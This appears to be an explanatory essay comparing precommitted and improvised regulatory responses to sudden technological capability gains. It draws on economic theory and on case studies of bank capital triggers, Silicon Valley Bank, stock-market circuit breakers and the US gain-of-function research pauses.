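# Responses agreed in advance and improvised responses when regulators meet capability surprises

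## The choice between planned and improvised responses, and how to judge it

Regulators sometimes learn that a technology can do something dangerous or disruptive that they did not foresee when they wrote their rules. They can then carry out a response they agreed on beforehand or improvise one. In the United States, this choice has come up over gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful), crypto firms, and most recently frontier AI models (those at or near the most capable of their time). Economists and lawyers have debated the same choice for much longer, usually under the name "rules versus discretion", and a good part of their reasoning applies here.

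Trading halts on US stock exchanges are a very pure example of a planned response. The exchanges halt all trading when the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, falls far enough in one day below the previous day's close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) lists the trigger levels as 7%, 13% and 20%. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, according to the US government's page for investors, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. Nobody has to decide on the day whether to halt trading, and every trader can calculate that morning which index level will trigger a halt.

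An agency might instead hear of a new danger during the week and have its lawyers write an order on Friday evening. They pick a legal power that seems to fit, decide which firms and products to cover, and send the order out. The firms learn the terms when it arrives, and it may have no end date. The US export-control order of June 2026 on two models from the AI company Anthropic is an improvised measure of this sort. Such an order has one advantage over the exchange's percentages: the people who write it have seen the danger.

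### Terms, and the range of real arrangements

A capability surprise is a sudden or unexpected gain in what a technology can do, or the sudden discovery of one, that existing rules did not anticipate. The definition includes discovery because an ability can go unnoticed in a product for months.

A precommitted response is a measure chosen before the event, with a stated trigger (the observable condition that activates the measure), a stated action and a person or body bound to take it. An improvised response is a measure that officials choose after the event, using whatever legal powers and information they have. An exit condition is the stated finding, date or procedure that ends a measure. The exchange's 15-minute limit is an exit condition, and an order improvised on a Friday evening can include one too.

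Regulators can plan for some surprises because a trigger can refer to a symptom and leave the cause open. A stock exchange can halt trading when prices fall 7% without knowing why they fell. Similarly, a regulator can decide in advance what to do if any product passes a certain test of dangerous ability, without guessing which product or when. The method fails if the danger shows up as a symptom that nobody listed, and the regulator then has to improvise.

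Most real arrangements lie between the exchange and the Friday order. A fixed rule leaves officials nothing to decide. A rule with an override works the same way unless a named official steps in to stop or extend the measure. A standing procedure settles who must meet, how soon and on what evidence, but leaves the outcome open. For example, a review board might have 30 days to approve, change or refuse an experiment. Under pure discretion, officials decide everything afterwards, including whether to act. An arrangement's name is a poor guide to how much discretion it leaves. A policy full of numerical thresholds is close to pure discretion if whoever wrote it can rewrite it on the day a product reaches one.

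### Three tests

A good response to a capability surprise, planned or not, should be proportionate, credible and reversible.

A proportionate measure is no broader, costlier or longer than the danger warrants, given what people knew at the time. Officials usually name the harm they fear, so one can judge whether a measure is proportionate by comparing that harm with the firms, products and activities it covers. A restriction on a danger that later proved imaginary may still have been proportionate if the evidence at the time was strong.

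A measure is credible if those it binds believe beforehand that it will be applied, and if someone carries it out when the trigger condition occurs. Evidence of credibility comes from what notice firms or researchers had and what, if anything, officials did once the condition occurred. Improvised measures have no trigger, so the closest equivalent is whether people could have foreseen the measure from the agency's earlier statements and conduct.

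A measure is reversible if officials can lift it promptly when the facts change, without lasting damage to those it affected. One can judge this by how long the measure took to lift and what damage remained. An agency may withdraw an order in an afternoon and still leave lasting damage, because by then a research group may have dispersed or a firm may have moved its business abroad.

The tests partly conflict. A measure that officials can drop at any moment is easy to reverse, so firms may doubt that it will last. An exit condition eases this conflict by tying the end of the measure to a fact rather than to officials' mood, but only if someone can observe whether the condition has been met.

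### Promises that stop being worth keeping

The classic argument for binding oneself in advance comes from macroeconomics. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government that chooses the best available action at every moment, with full information and the public's interests at heart, can still end up with a worse result than one that follows a rule. The background document for the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics, which the two men shared, treats this time-consistency problem as the article's key insight. The result was surprising because it holds even in a society of identical households. Complaints about a greedy despot, or about any government whose citizens have conflicting goals, are easier to understand, as Stokey (2003) remarks in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*.

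One of their examples is a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody built houses there, but once the houses stand, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. To use invented numbers, suppose that a hundred families would each gain $10,000 by building on the plain instead of elsewhere, $1 million in all. Levees would cost $3 million, and without them floods would do $5 million of damage, or $50,000 per house. The government announces that it will never build levees. If the families believe this, each compares a gain of $10,000 with a loss of $50,000 and builds somewhere else, so there is no flood damage and no need for levees.

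However, the families can predict what the government will do. Once there are a hundred houses on the plain, it will spend $3 million on levees rather than accept $5 million of damage. (It would do the same for any number of houses above sixty.) So the families build, the government breaks its promise, and society spends $3 million to obtain a benefit of $1 million. Society loses $2 million even though no one makes a foolish decision, because everyone can foresee that the promise will not be worth keeping once the houses are built.

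Kydland and Prescott state the general case with two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in each period, x₁ and x₂ the public's decisions, and S the measure of how well society does. The public's first decision depends on both policies, x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂), because people look ahead. Its second depends on the policies and on what people did earlier, x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). In period two x₁ is already history, and a government that does its best from there chooses π₂ so that

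∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could bind itself in period one would choose π₂ so that the same expression plus one more term equals zero:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁].

The additional term is the effect of the expected later policy on what people do now, multiplied by the value of that effect to society. In the flood plain example, it represents the houses that families would not have built. Discretion leaves this term out, which is harmless only when the term is zero, either because people do not react to the policy they expect or because their reaction makes no difference to anyone.

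Their best-known application concerns inflation. They assume that unemployment follows u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*, where x is inflation, xᵉ the inflation that people expect, u* the natural rate of unemployment and λ a positive constant. A central bank can push unemployment below u* only by producing more inflation than people expected. If people know that the bank is tempted to do this, they expect the higher inflation from the start, so xᵉ equals x and the country gets higher inflation while unemployment stays at u*.

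In the same article, Kydland and Prescott describe a simulation relevant to repeated improvisation. Policymakers adjust a tax credit for investment, watch firms adapt, and then adjust the credit again as though firms would not adapt a second time. In one run, the economy did better for two rounds and deteriorated after the third. It settled into a state clearly worse than if the government had left the credit alone. The difference was roughly equivalent to missing the targets by 10 percent on average. In another run, the swings grew with every round.

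How much of this applies to a capability surprise depends on whether the regulator is dealing with people who respond to its announcements. A laboratory that handles a virus does respond, though the virus does not, and so do investors in a crypto exchange or an AI company. Once a firm has built a product, hired staff and signed up customers, a regulator that threatens to keep unsafe products off the market is in the same position as the government with the flood plain. If the firm expects the regulator to give way, it has less reason to pay for safeguards early. The loss then occurs long before the surprise, so officials can easily overlook it when they weigh their options on the day.

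Kydland and Prescott wanted policy rules to be simple and easily understood, so that the public could see at once when a policymaker departed from them, and slow and difficult to change "in all but emergency situations". They suggested that Congress might legislate monetary and fiscal rules that would take effect only after two years. That delay makes sense for the money supply, but when developers release new models every few months, a rule that takes two years to change may be out of date for most of its life. A capability surprise is also, almost by definition, the kind of emergency they exempted. Their argument therefore supports committing in advance where firms' early decisions depend on what they expect regulators to do, but leaves open how officials should respond to a danger no one anticipated.

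### Rules and standards

Legal scholars approach this choice by comparing the resources each option requires. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, but they leave a standard vague for a judge or official to fill in afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Rules generally take more work to write, because someone has to find out in advance what the limit should be. Standards take more work to use, because each driver has to guess what a court will call unreasonable and each court has to decide again.

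The frequency of the conduct therefore matters a great deal. Millions of people drive every day, so the effort of settling on a number is soon worthwhile. Capability surprises are rare and differ from one another, so most of the work of writing long, detailed rules for them would go into cases that never happen. But standards are hardest to interpret during a surprise, when firms and officials may have days, perhaps hours, to settle what an "unacceptable risk" is while large sums depend on the answer. Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires, even before any enforcement.

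Kaplow separates when a law's content is set from how detailed it is, two things that are easy to confuse. Rules written in advance and orders written afterwards can both be either crude or detailed. The complaint that rules cover too much and too little at once is mostly a complaint about crude ones. A speed limit of 55 mph prohibits a careful driver from going faster on an empty road but allows another to drive at 50 on ice. A threshold on a test of dangerous capabilities will also lead to both kinds of mistake. A more detailed threshold will lead to fewer, but it will take more work to write and apply. These mistakes are the main reason to doubt that responses agreed in advance will be proportionate.

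### The value of waiting

When an action is hard to undo and time will bring more information, waiting has a value that regulators can calculate. This is a better argument for discretion than a general appeal to flexibility.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and produces one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now yields an expected profit of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected profit is worth $386 today. Waiting is therefore worth $86, even though the firm gives up a year of sales. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost sales would outweigh the benefit of knowing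 the price, and the firm should build at once. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, had already stated the general principle that one should invest only when the cost of deferring the project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Environmental economists call the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible decision "quasi-option value", a term the OECD explains in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis.

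A regulator's inaction can be irreversible too. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, distinguishes two kinds of irreversibility. Money that firms must spend to comply with a policy and can never recover is a reason to wait, while environmental damage that no later policy can repair is a reason to act early. Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, had made the point about lasting damage in 1974. Which reason is stronger depends on the size of the unrecoverable spending and of the lasting damage.

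Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, works through a case in which waiting is only slightly better than acting now. A policy costs $2 billion and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton of the pollutant in the environment does $20 of harm a year, and in ten years that figure will change to either $10 or $30, with equal chances. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation favours adopting the policy now by half a billion dollars, but it leaves out the option of waiting ten years and adopting the policy only if the harm turns out high. Waiting has an expected saving of $1.330 billion and an expected cost from the extra pollution of $1.243 billion, so it is better by $87 million.

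Pindyck then supposes that the government can reverse the policy after ten years and recover 90 percent of its cost. That change alone makes acting now better than waiting by $98 million. If the pollutant decays by 1 percent a year instead of 2 percent, acting now is better by $162 million, even when none of the cost is recoverable.

The figures are for a made-up pollutant and should not be applied to pathogens or software, but the relation between reversibility and timing still holds for them. Officials who can easily undo a restriction can justify starting it on weaker evidence, so reversibility affects when to act as well as how gently to treat the people concerned. Some harms from technology are also permanent in Pindyck's sense. For example, once a developer has published an AI model's files, no regulator can recall the copies.

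Waiting has value only if somebody learns something in the meantime, a condition that defenders of discretion sometimes overlook. In the widget example, the price becomes known without anyone investigating, but the danger of a new technology may stay unclear until someone runs the tests. An agency that writes its order within hours of the first alarm has not waited, so it gives up the predictability of a rule without getting the information that would have made up for it.

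### A break-even illustration

A small model shows how speed, false alarms and exit conditions trade off. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

An alarm goes off. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, d the number of days that officials need to improvise a response, and L the harm per day while a real danger goes unchecked. Under an automatic rule the restriction starts at once. If the alarm is false, the mistaken restriction lasts r days and costs C per day. When the alarm is real, the rule saves d days of harm, worth d·L. When it is false, the rule wastes r·C. Weighting each by its probability, the automatic rule is the better choice if

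p·d·L > (1 − p)·r·C.

Suppose one alarm in twenty is real (p = 0.05), improvising takes 20 days, a day of unchecked harm is ten times as bad as a day of restriction (L = 10, C = 1), and a mistaken restriction lasts 20 days (r = 20). The left side is 0.05 × 20 × 10 = 10 and the right side is 0.95 × 20 × 1 = 19, so the rule is worse than improvising. An exit condition, such as a test that must take place within five days and ends the restriction if it finds nothing, cuts r to 5 and the right side to 4.75. The rule is then clearly better, although the alarm is no more reliable. The two options break even when a mistaken restriction lasts about ten and a half days. With r = 20, at least 9.1 percent of alarms must be real for the rule to match improvising, compared with 2.4 percent when r = 5.

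The model depends on five assumptions. First, harm and cost build up evenly from day to day, so no single day is catastrophic. Second, once a restriction on a real danger is in place, it works equally well and costs the same whoever designed it. Third, firms behave the same under either system. This leaves out Kydland and Prescott's argument and so understates the case for rules, but it also ignores firms that learn to stay just below a threshold, which would weaken that case. Fourth, the trigger catches every real danger. Fifth, the improviser never raises a false alarm, which favors improvisation.

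The last two of these assumptions are easy to relax. If improvising officials restrict something harmless in one false alarm out of ten, and each such mistake lasts 100 days because the order has no exit condition, the expected loss from improvising rises by 0.95 × 0.1 × 100 = 9.5. The total is then 19.5, against 19 for the automatic rule with its own 20-day mistakes, so the rule is slightly better. If instead officials make no mistakes when they improvise, but the trigger catches only 40 percent of real dangers and they have to improvise for the others, the benefit of the rule drops from 10 to 4. That is less than the 4.75 lost to false alarms under the five-day exit condition, so improvising is better again.

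## Bank tripwires and market halts, 1987 to 2023

Real triggers miss some dangers and register others late, whereas the break-even model began by assuming a trigger that catches every real danger. Finance has the longest record of these misses and delays. US stock exchanges have had rules for halting a falling market since 1988, and US bank regulators have had mandatory steps for failing banks since the early 1990s.

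### How the bank thresholds work

After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, critics faulted federal regulators for acting too late and too gently against failing institutions. Congress responded in 1991 with a "prompt corrective action" law, which requires regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital shrinks. Capital is roughly what a bank's owners would have left if it sold everything it owned and paid its debts. Losses reduce capital first, and once it is gone, they fall on uninsured depositors and on the Deposit Insurance Fund, which generally covers up to $250,000 per depositor.

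The law, in govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, defines five categories and leaves most of the percentages to regulators. The levels below come from *Bank Regulation* (2011), an evaluation by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The risk-based ratio is capital divided by assets weighted by risk, and the leverage ratio is capital divided by average total assets.

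| Category | Risk-based ratio | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | No payout to owners that would leave the bank undercapitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | Same |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Bank must file a plan to restore its capital; limits on growth, new branches and acquisitions |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Regulator must take at least one action from a list, such as forcing a share sale or dismissing directors; limits on executives' pay |
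| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Same test | Regulator must appoint a receiver within 90 days or justify an alternative |

A bank has to meet every ratio to count as adequately capitalized. In GAO's example, a growing bank with a risk-based ratio of 9 percent but a leverage ratio of 3.5 percent is undercapitalized. It generally has 45 days to submit its capital restoration plan, and the regulator then has about 60 days to act on it. The regulator may accept the plan only if its assumptions are realistic and any parent company guarantees that the bank will comply. The parent is liable for up to 5 percent of the bank's assets, and its guarantee ends when the bank has been adequately capitalized, on average, in each of four consecutive quarters.

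When a bank becomes critically undercapitalized, its regulator has 90 days to appoint a conservator, or a receiver to take over the bank and wind it up. The regulator may do something else if it documents why that would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees. This permission lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes its case again. The regulator must appoint a receiver if the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average in the quarter that starts 270 days after it first became so. The only exception requires, among other things, that the bank has positive net worth and a falling share of bad loans, and that the heads of the regulator and the FDIC both certify that they do not expect it to fail.

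This rule has an override that gets harder to use as time passes. It addresses the flood plain problem, in which a government will always find a reason to rescue houses once they are built. Regulators told GAO that the law gives state officials a way to close banks "often in the face of significant pressure to forbear".

### A trigger that lags the danger

The thresholds appeared to work for fifteen years. The number of undercapitalized banks and thrifts fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, although GAO attributed the decline partly to a strong economy. The financial crisis was the law's first serious test.

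Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest capital categories, which made them subject to prompt corrective action, and 270 of them failed. According to GAO's 2011 evaluation, all 270 failures caused losses to the insurance fund, with a median loss of 27.7 percent of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without first becoming subject to prompt corrective action, and their median loss was 29.1 percent. After GAO controlled for the banks' financial condition, losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower for banks that had gone through the process, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 299 banks that went through the process and did not fail, only 30 were open and out of trouble at the end of the period.

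These figures cannot show how much the law helped. FDIC officials said that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and banks that stayed healthy this way appear in neither group of failures. FDIC staff also said that the 90-day deadline gives potential buyers time to study a failing bank, which raises bids. But for banks that did cross a threshold, the mandatory steps seem to have made little difference to the final loss.

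The main reason is that capital falls late. When borrowers miss payments, the bank's earnings and loan quality suffer first, and its reported capital drops only when it recognizes the losses. In early 2008, before most of the failures in 2009 and 2010, bad loans made up 4.5 percent of assets at banks that later failed and 1.3 percent at comparable healthy banks. Once capital did fall, it fell quickly. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less, and about 40 percent of those that went through the process skipped the first threshold and entered at one of the two lower levels.

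Regulators using their own judgment also often waited to act, even when they saw the danger well before a bank reached the capital trigger. The law has never prevented them from acting early by other means. Among 252 failed banks that GAO reviewed, 82.5 percent had been on a regulator's watch list in the two years before they failed, with a median of 631 days between listing and failure. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, about 28 percent received no enforcement action outside the capital rules until their last 90 days. That share fell to about 8 percent for later failures.

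GAO therefore recommended that regulators consider additional triggers. It tested a statistical model that combined capital with earnings, bad loans, liquid securities and unstable funding. Using data from early 2008, the model gave banks that later failed without triggering the capital rules an average 20 percent chance of failing within a year, compared with about 3 percent for healthy banks. However, a trigger set to act earlier will also catch more healthy banks, and some will take costly measures to avoid it.

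### A danger the trigger does not measure

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, stayed well above the capital thresholds. Its parent company had a core capital ratio of 12.1 percent at the end of 2022, according to the Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor. A bank needed at least 6.5 percent to count as well capitalized.

Silicon Valley Bank's trouble began when its deposits grew from about $45 billion in 2017 to more than $200 billion in March 2022, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds. Those bonds lost value when interest rates rose from 0.25 to 4.5 percent during 2022. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that over 94 percent of deposits were above the insurance limit, which gave depositors good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

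On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2 billion in new capital. The next day customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits. Requests for March 10 came to $100 billion. California's regulator closed the bank that day, a Friday, and on Sunday New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, which was also well capitalized.

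Accounting rules had kept most of the losses out of the capital ratio. Banks do not have to deduct losses on bonds that they intend to hold to maturity, and Silicon Valley Bank had put most of its bonds in this class. Counting the losses on its other bonds would have lowered the ratio only to 10.4 percent. Congressional Research Service's *Banks’ Unrealized Losses, Part 2* (2023) cites an FDIC official's estimate that the bonds held to maturity accounted for 85 percent of the bank's securities losses. Since the losses on its other bonds were about $2.5 billion, this implies losses of roughly $14 billion on the bonds held to maturity, close to the bank's entire capital of $15.5 billion. Banks partly choose how to classify their bonds. One study that the report describes found that US banks moved $900 billion of securities into the held-to-maturity class during 2022 and so avoided recognizing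 $175 billion in losses.

Regulators had relaxed a trigger that measured the danger more directly, the liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's easily sold assets with the cash it would lose in a 30-day crisis. The Federal Reserve narrowed the requirement in 2019, following a 2018 law, and it did not apply to Silicon Valley Bank's parent when the bank failed. The Federal Reserve calculated that the company would have missed the old requirement of 100 percent every month from March 2022, with a ratio of 83 percent in February 2023, though it might have managed its money differently under a stricter rule. Meeting the requirement would not have stopped the run, because the shortfall was about $14 billion and customers asked for three times that in a day. But supervisors would have had a warning a year earlier.

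GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) traces supervisors' concerns about liquidity and risk management at both banks back to 2018. The Federal Reserve started an informal enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in July 2022 and had not finished it eight months later. The FDIC issued one against Signature the day before the bank failed. The Federal Reserve's own review (2023) concluded that supervisors did not take sufficient steps even after identifying vulnerabilities.

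Over that weekend, officials improvised two measures. The first was to protect every deposit at both banks. The FDIC must normally handle a failed bank in the way that costs the insurance fund least, so it cannot protect uninsured depositors if that would add to the loss. The 1991 legislation that created the capital thresholds allows an exception when following this rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must each recommend the exception by a two-thirds vote, and the Treasury secretary decides after consulting the president. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) describes how the agencies completed this process in roughly two days. The second measure was the Bank Term Funding Program, through which the Federal Reserve offered other banks emergency loans of up to a year, with $25 billion of credit protection from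 the Treasury.

Congress had agreed on the procedure thirty years in advance, and only the decision to use it was new, which probably explains much of the speed. Deposit outflows from smaller banks slowed the following week and then stabilized, though GAO notes that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. The rescue also weakened the promise to enforce the $250,000 limit, which gives large depositors a reason to watch their bank's risks. They have less reason to do so if they expect officials to waive the limit.

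Congress has not changed the trigger since. The web page for GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) lists its proposal for triggers not based on capital as still open in February 2026. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its procedures for escalating concerns. FDIC officials had raised a serious objection to triggers not based on capital, which was that the factors behind past crises may not matter in the next one. For example, GAO's 2011 study measured liquidity by the amount of securities a bank held, and more securities meant a lower risk of failure. Silicon Valley Bank would have looked unusually safe on that indicator, because it held 55 percent of its assets in securities, over twice the share at its peers.

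### Trading halts and the rush to sell

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies, fell 22.6 percent. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady recommended coordinated trading halts across the markets for stocks, options and futures, to give traders time to find out what was happening and look for buyers. The exchanges adopted such halts, known as circuit breakers, the following year.

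The exchanges set the first triggers in index points, which was a mistake because a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage as the Dow rose. In 1988, the first halt required a fall of 250 points, then about 12 percent of the Dow. By October 27, 1997, the exchanges had raised the first trigger to 350 points, but the Dow had risen so far that this was less than 5 percent. Trading stopped for half an hour that afternoon. About 25 minutes after it resumed, the index reached the second trigger, at 550 points, and the market closed early, down about 7 percent. The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998. They adopted the present levels of 7, 13 and 20 percent of the S&P 500 in 2013, after a sudden crash in May 2010 took about 9 percent off the Dow without triggering a halt.

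The new levels first triggered halts in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The S&P 500 fell 7 percent on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, setting off a 15-minute halt each time. On the first three days the market fell further after the halt and closed down 7.6, 9.5 and 12.0 percent. It never reached the 13 percent trigger. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later judged that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, although no one can know how the market would have moved without them. The mechanism did very well as a commitment, since traders knew the levels beforehand, the exchanges applied them every time, and each halt ended on schedule.

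China's experience was much worse. Its circuit breaker took effect at the start of 2016 and tracked the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A move of 5 percent stopped trading for 15 minutes, and 7 percent closed the market for the day. Both triggers went off on January 4, the first trading day, and again on January 7, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening, after four trading days, and said it had drawn prices toward the threshold.

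Economists call this the magnet effect. Someone who wants to sell today and sees that the market may soon close has a reason to sell now. If enough people do this, they push the price to the trigger. In China the second threshold was only 2 percentage points below the first, so when trading resumed after the first halt, traders could see that the market might close for the day within minutes. In the United States the gap is 6 points, and reaching the second level does not close the market for the day.

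The mechanism has stronger support in theory than in data. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, model investors who cannot adjust their holdings while the market is closed. In the model, volatility rises as prices near the threshold, and so does the chance of reaching it. Cho, Russell, Tiao and colleagues (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied individual shares in Taiwan, where daily price moves are capped, and found clear evidence that prices accelerated toward the upper limit but only weak evidence for the lower one. China's experience in 2016 is also imperfect evidence, because investors were worried about a weakening currency and the coming end of a ban on share sales by large owners. Chinese shares rose on the day after the suspension but lost more than a fifth of their value over January. The circuit breaker probably deepened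 the losses on the two days it was triggered, but it did not cause the month's decline.

### From prices and capital to new capabilities

Triggers based on what a technology can do, such as the capability thresholds in AI developers' safety policies, can fail in the same three ways. They can lag behind the danger, as bank capital did in 2008. They can cause what they are meant to prevent, for example if researchers or firms hurry to finish work before a restriction takes effect. They can also miss a danger because they don't measure its source, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank.

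The comparison with finance has limits, most of which make a technology regulator's task harder. An exchange computes its index throughout the day, and an index that has fallen 7 percent has usually passed 6 percent on the way. Banks report their capital every quarter in a standard form. People test for dangerous abilities only occasionally, and the results depend on which tests they choose and how hard they try to elicit those abilities. Between tests, a capability can pass several thresholds, much as many banks skipped the first level of the capital rules, but the regulator may not find out for months.

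Financial regulators also have many cases to learn from. GAO could compare hundreds of failed banks and estimate how well other indicators would have predicted their failure. Officials who set a threshold for a new capability may have no earlier cases, so they can hardly tell whether a trigger comes too late until it has failed. It is also easy to set a low trigger for trading halts because a mistaken one lasts 15 minutes, while a mistaken halt to a research program can last for years.

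## The gain-of-function pause and the review systems that replaced it, 2011 to 2026

The US government has twice stopped paying for research that could make dangerous pathogens more dangerous. The first halt began in October 2014 and lasted until December 2017, though officials had expected it to end in 2015. The second began in May 2025 and was still in force in early December 2026. Between the two, the government relied on a standing review of risky proposals, which examined four projects. The field has therefore had both an improvised halt and a planned review, and each ran long enough to judge.

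### Bird flu in ferrets

Gain of function is any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Such changes happen all the time in nature, and scientists also make them on purpose, often harmlessly. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that US policies use the term more narrowly, for studies of pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

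The term "gain of function" entered public debate in 2011, when two groups of researchers altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. H5N1 had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, compared with an estimated 1.1 percent for COVID-19 in the United States, but it rarely spread between people. The experiments suggested that it could acquire that ability.

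The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had paid for the studies. Officials therefore learned of the danger from work they had approved, and the papers were already written by the time they had to decide whether the work should be published. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, first asked the journals to leave out the details. Evans (2018) recounts in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* that the board dropped its objection after reading revised drafts, in which the researchers defended the work's benefits for public health.

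The arguments about such experiments have changed little since. Supporters point out that viruses mutate constantly, so knowing which changes are dangerous can help governments choose which vaccines to develop and stockpile. Some add that only experiments on the virus itself can prove that it can gain an ability, while other methods only suggest it. Opponents reply that the changes seen in a laboratory may never arise in nature, and that safer research would bring most of the same benefits. They also fear that a modified virus could escape and start a pandemic. Nobody can settle the dispute by calculation, because no single body collects reports of US laboratory accidents and the chance of an escape is largely guesswork.

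In January 2012, leading influenza researchers, including the heads of both groups, announced a voluntary 60-day halt to this kind of work on H5N1 so that governments and the public could discuss it. The halt lasted about a year. The researchers ended it in January 2013, and new federal rules followed in February (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*). No one could enforce the halt. It probably held because few laboratories could do the work and each would soon have heard if another had resumed.

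*History of Research Oversight Policies*, published by ASPR, the preparedness office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), lists the rules that came out of the controversy. A March 2012 policy required federal agencies to review their research on 15 pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of risky experiment. In February 2013, HHS added a special review for proposals likely to produce H5N1 viruses that spread between mammals through the air. A third policy, in September 2014, made universities and other research institutions responsible for spotting risky work too. The government now had a written response to the surprise of 2011, but it was tied closely to the virus that had caused the alarm. Neither the 15-agent list nor the H5N1 review covered the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

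### The funding pause of October 2014

Two accidents unrelated to gain-of-function research set off the federal pause. In June 2014, a lapse at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention exposed as many as 75 scientists to anthrax. A few weeks later, Food and Drug Administration staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in storage. Akst noted in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that the September 2014 policy had left out gain-of-function research, so laboratories had little reason to expect a halt a month later.

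The accidents still mattered because they changed people's estimates of how likely an escape was, even at well-funded federal laboratories. The ferret experiments had already changed estimates of how bad one could be. ASPR explained at the time that the year's incidents had led the government to reassess the risks and benefits. But officials had known about the new capability for three years, and they used their improvised response to the accidents to deal with an older worry.

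On October 17, 2014, the U.S. government stopped funding for projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). Under NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, scientists could go on testing naturally occurring viruses unless they expected the tests to have the same effect. The head of a funding agency could also grant an exception for research urgently necessary to protect public health or national security.

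The pause bound only researchers who needed federal money. The government asked everyone else doing such work to stop voluntarily, Newsday reported. This left a sizable gap. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific later estimated that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. The source of funding doesn't change how dangerous a virus is, but the White House could withhold grants at once, while a general ban would probably have needed an act of Congress.

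NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID, sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, naming the projects and contracts it believed the pause covered. Some researchers objected that the broad wording stopped work with little connection to the ferret experiments. The clearest example was the MERS studies, which were meant to develop an animal model of a disease that was then killing people in the Middle East. *NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies* (Root, 2014) reports that NIH let some MERS and influenza studies resume in December 2014. NIH exempted seven of the 18 projects in all.

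The exemptions can be used to defend or criticize the pause. Officials corrected some of their mistakes within about two months, which is fast for a federal agency. But they let more than a third of the projects go ahead after reviewing them again, so perhaps they should have reviewed them more carefully before sending the letters.

The pause also did not stop a disputed project by EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research organization that had NIH money for work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Some of the experiments combined parts of different viruses. Critics argue that the pause should have covered these experiments. Others argue that it did not apply, because the original virus could already infect human cells and the experiments did not make it more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that the project met neither the criteria of the pause nor those of the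 review that replaced it. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how grant managers passed the proposal to an internal NIH committee that decided which studies counted as gain-of-function. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group with a strong view on the matter, but its account shows that NIH staff made the borderline decisions.

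### How the pause ended

The pause had no fixed end date and would last until the government adopted a new policy on gain-of-function research. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that the process was expected to end in 2015. It took until December 19, 2017, three years and two months after the pause was announced.

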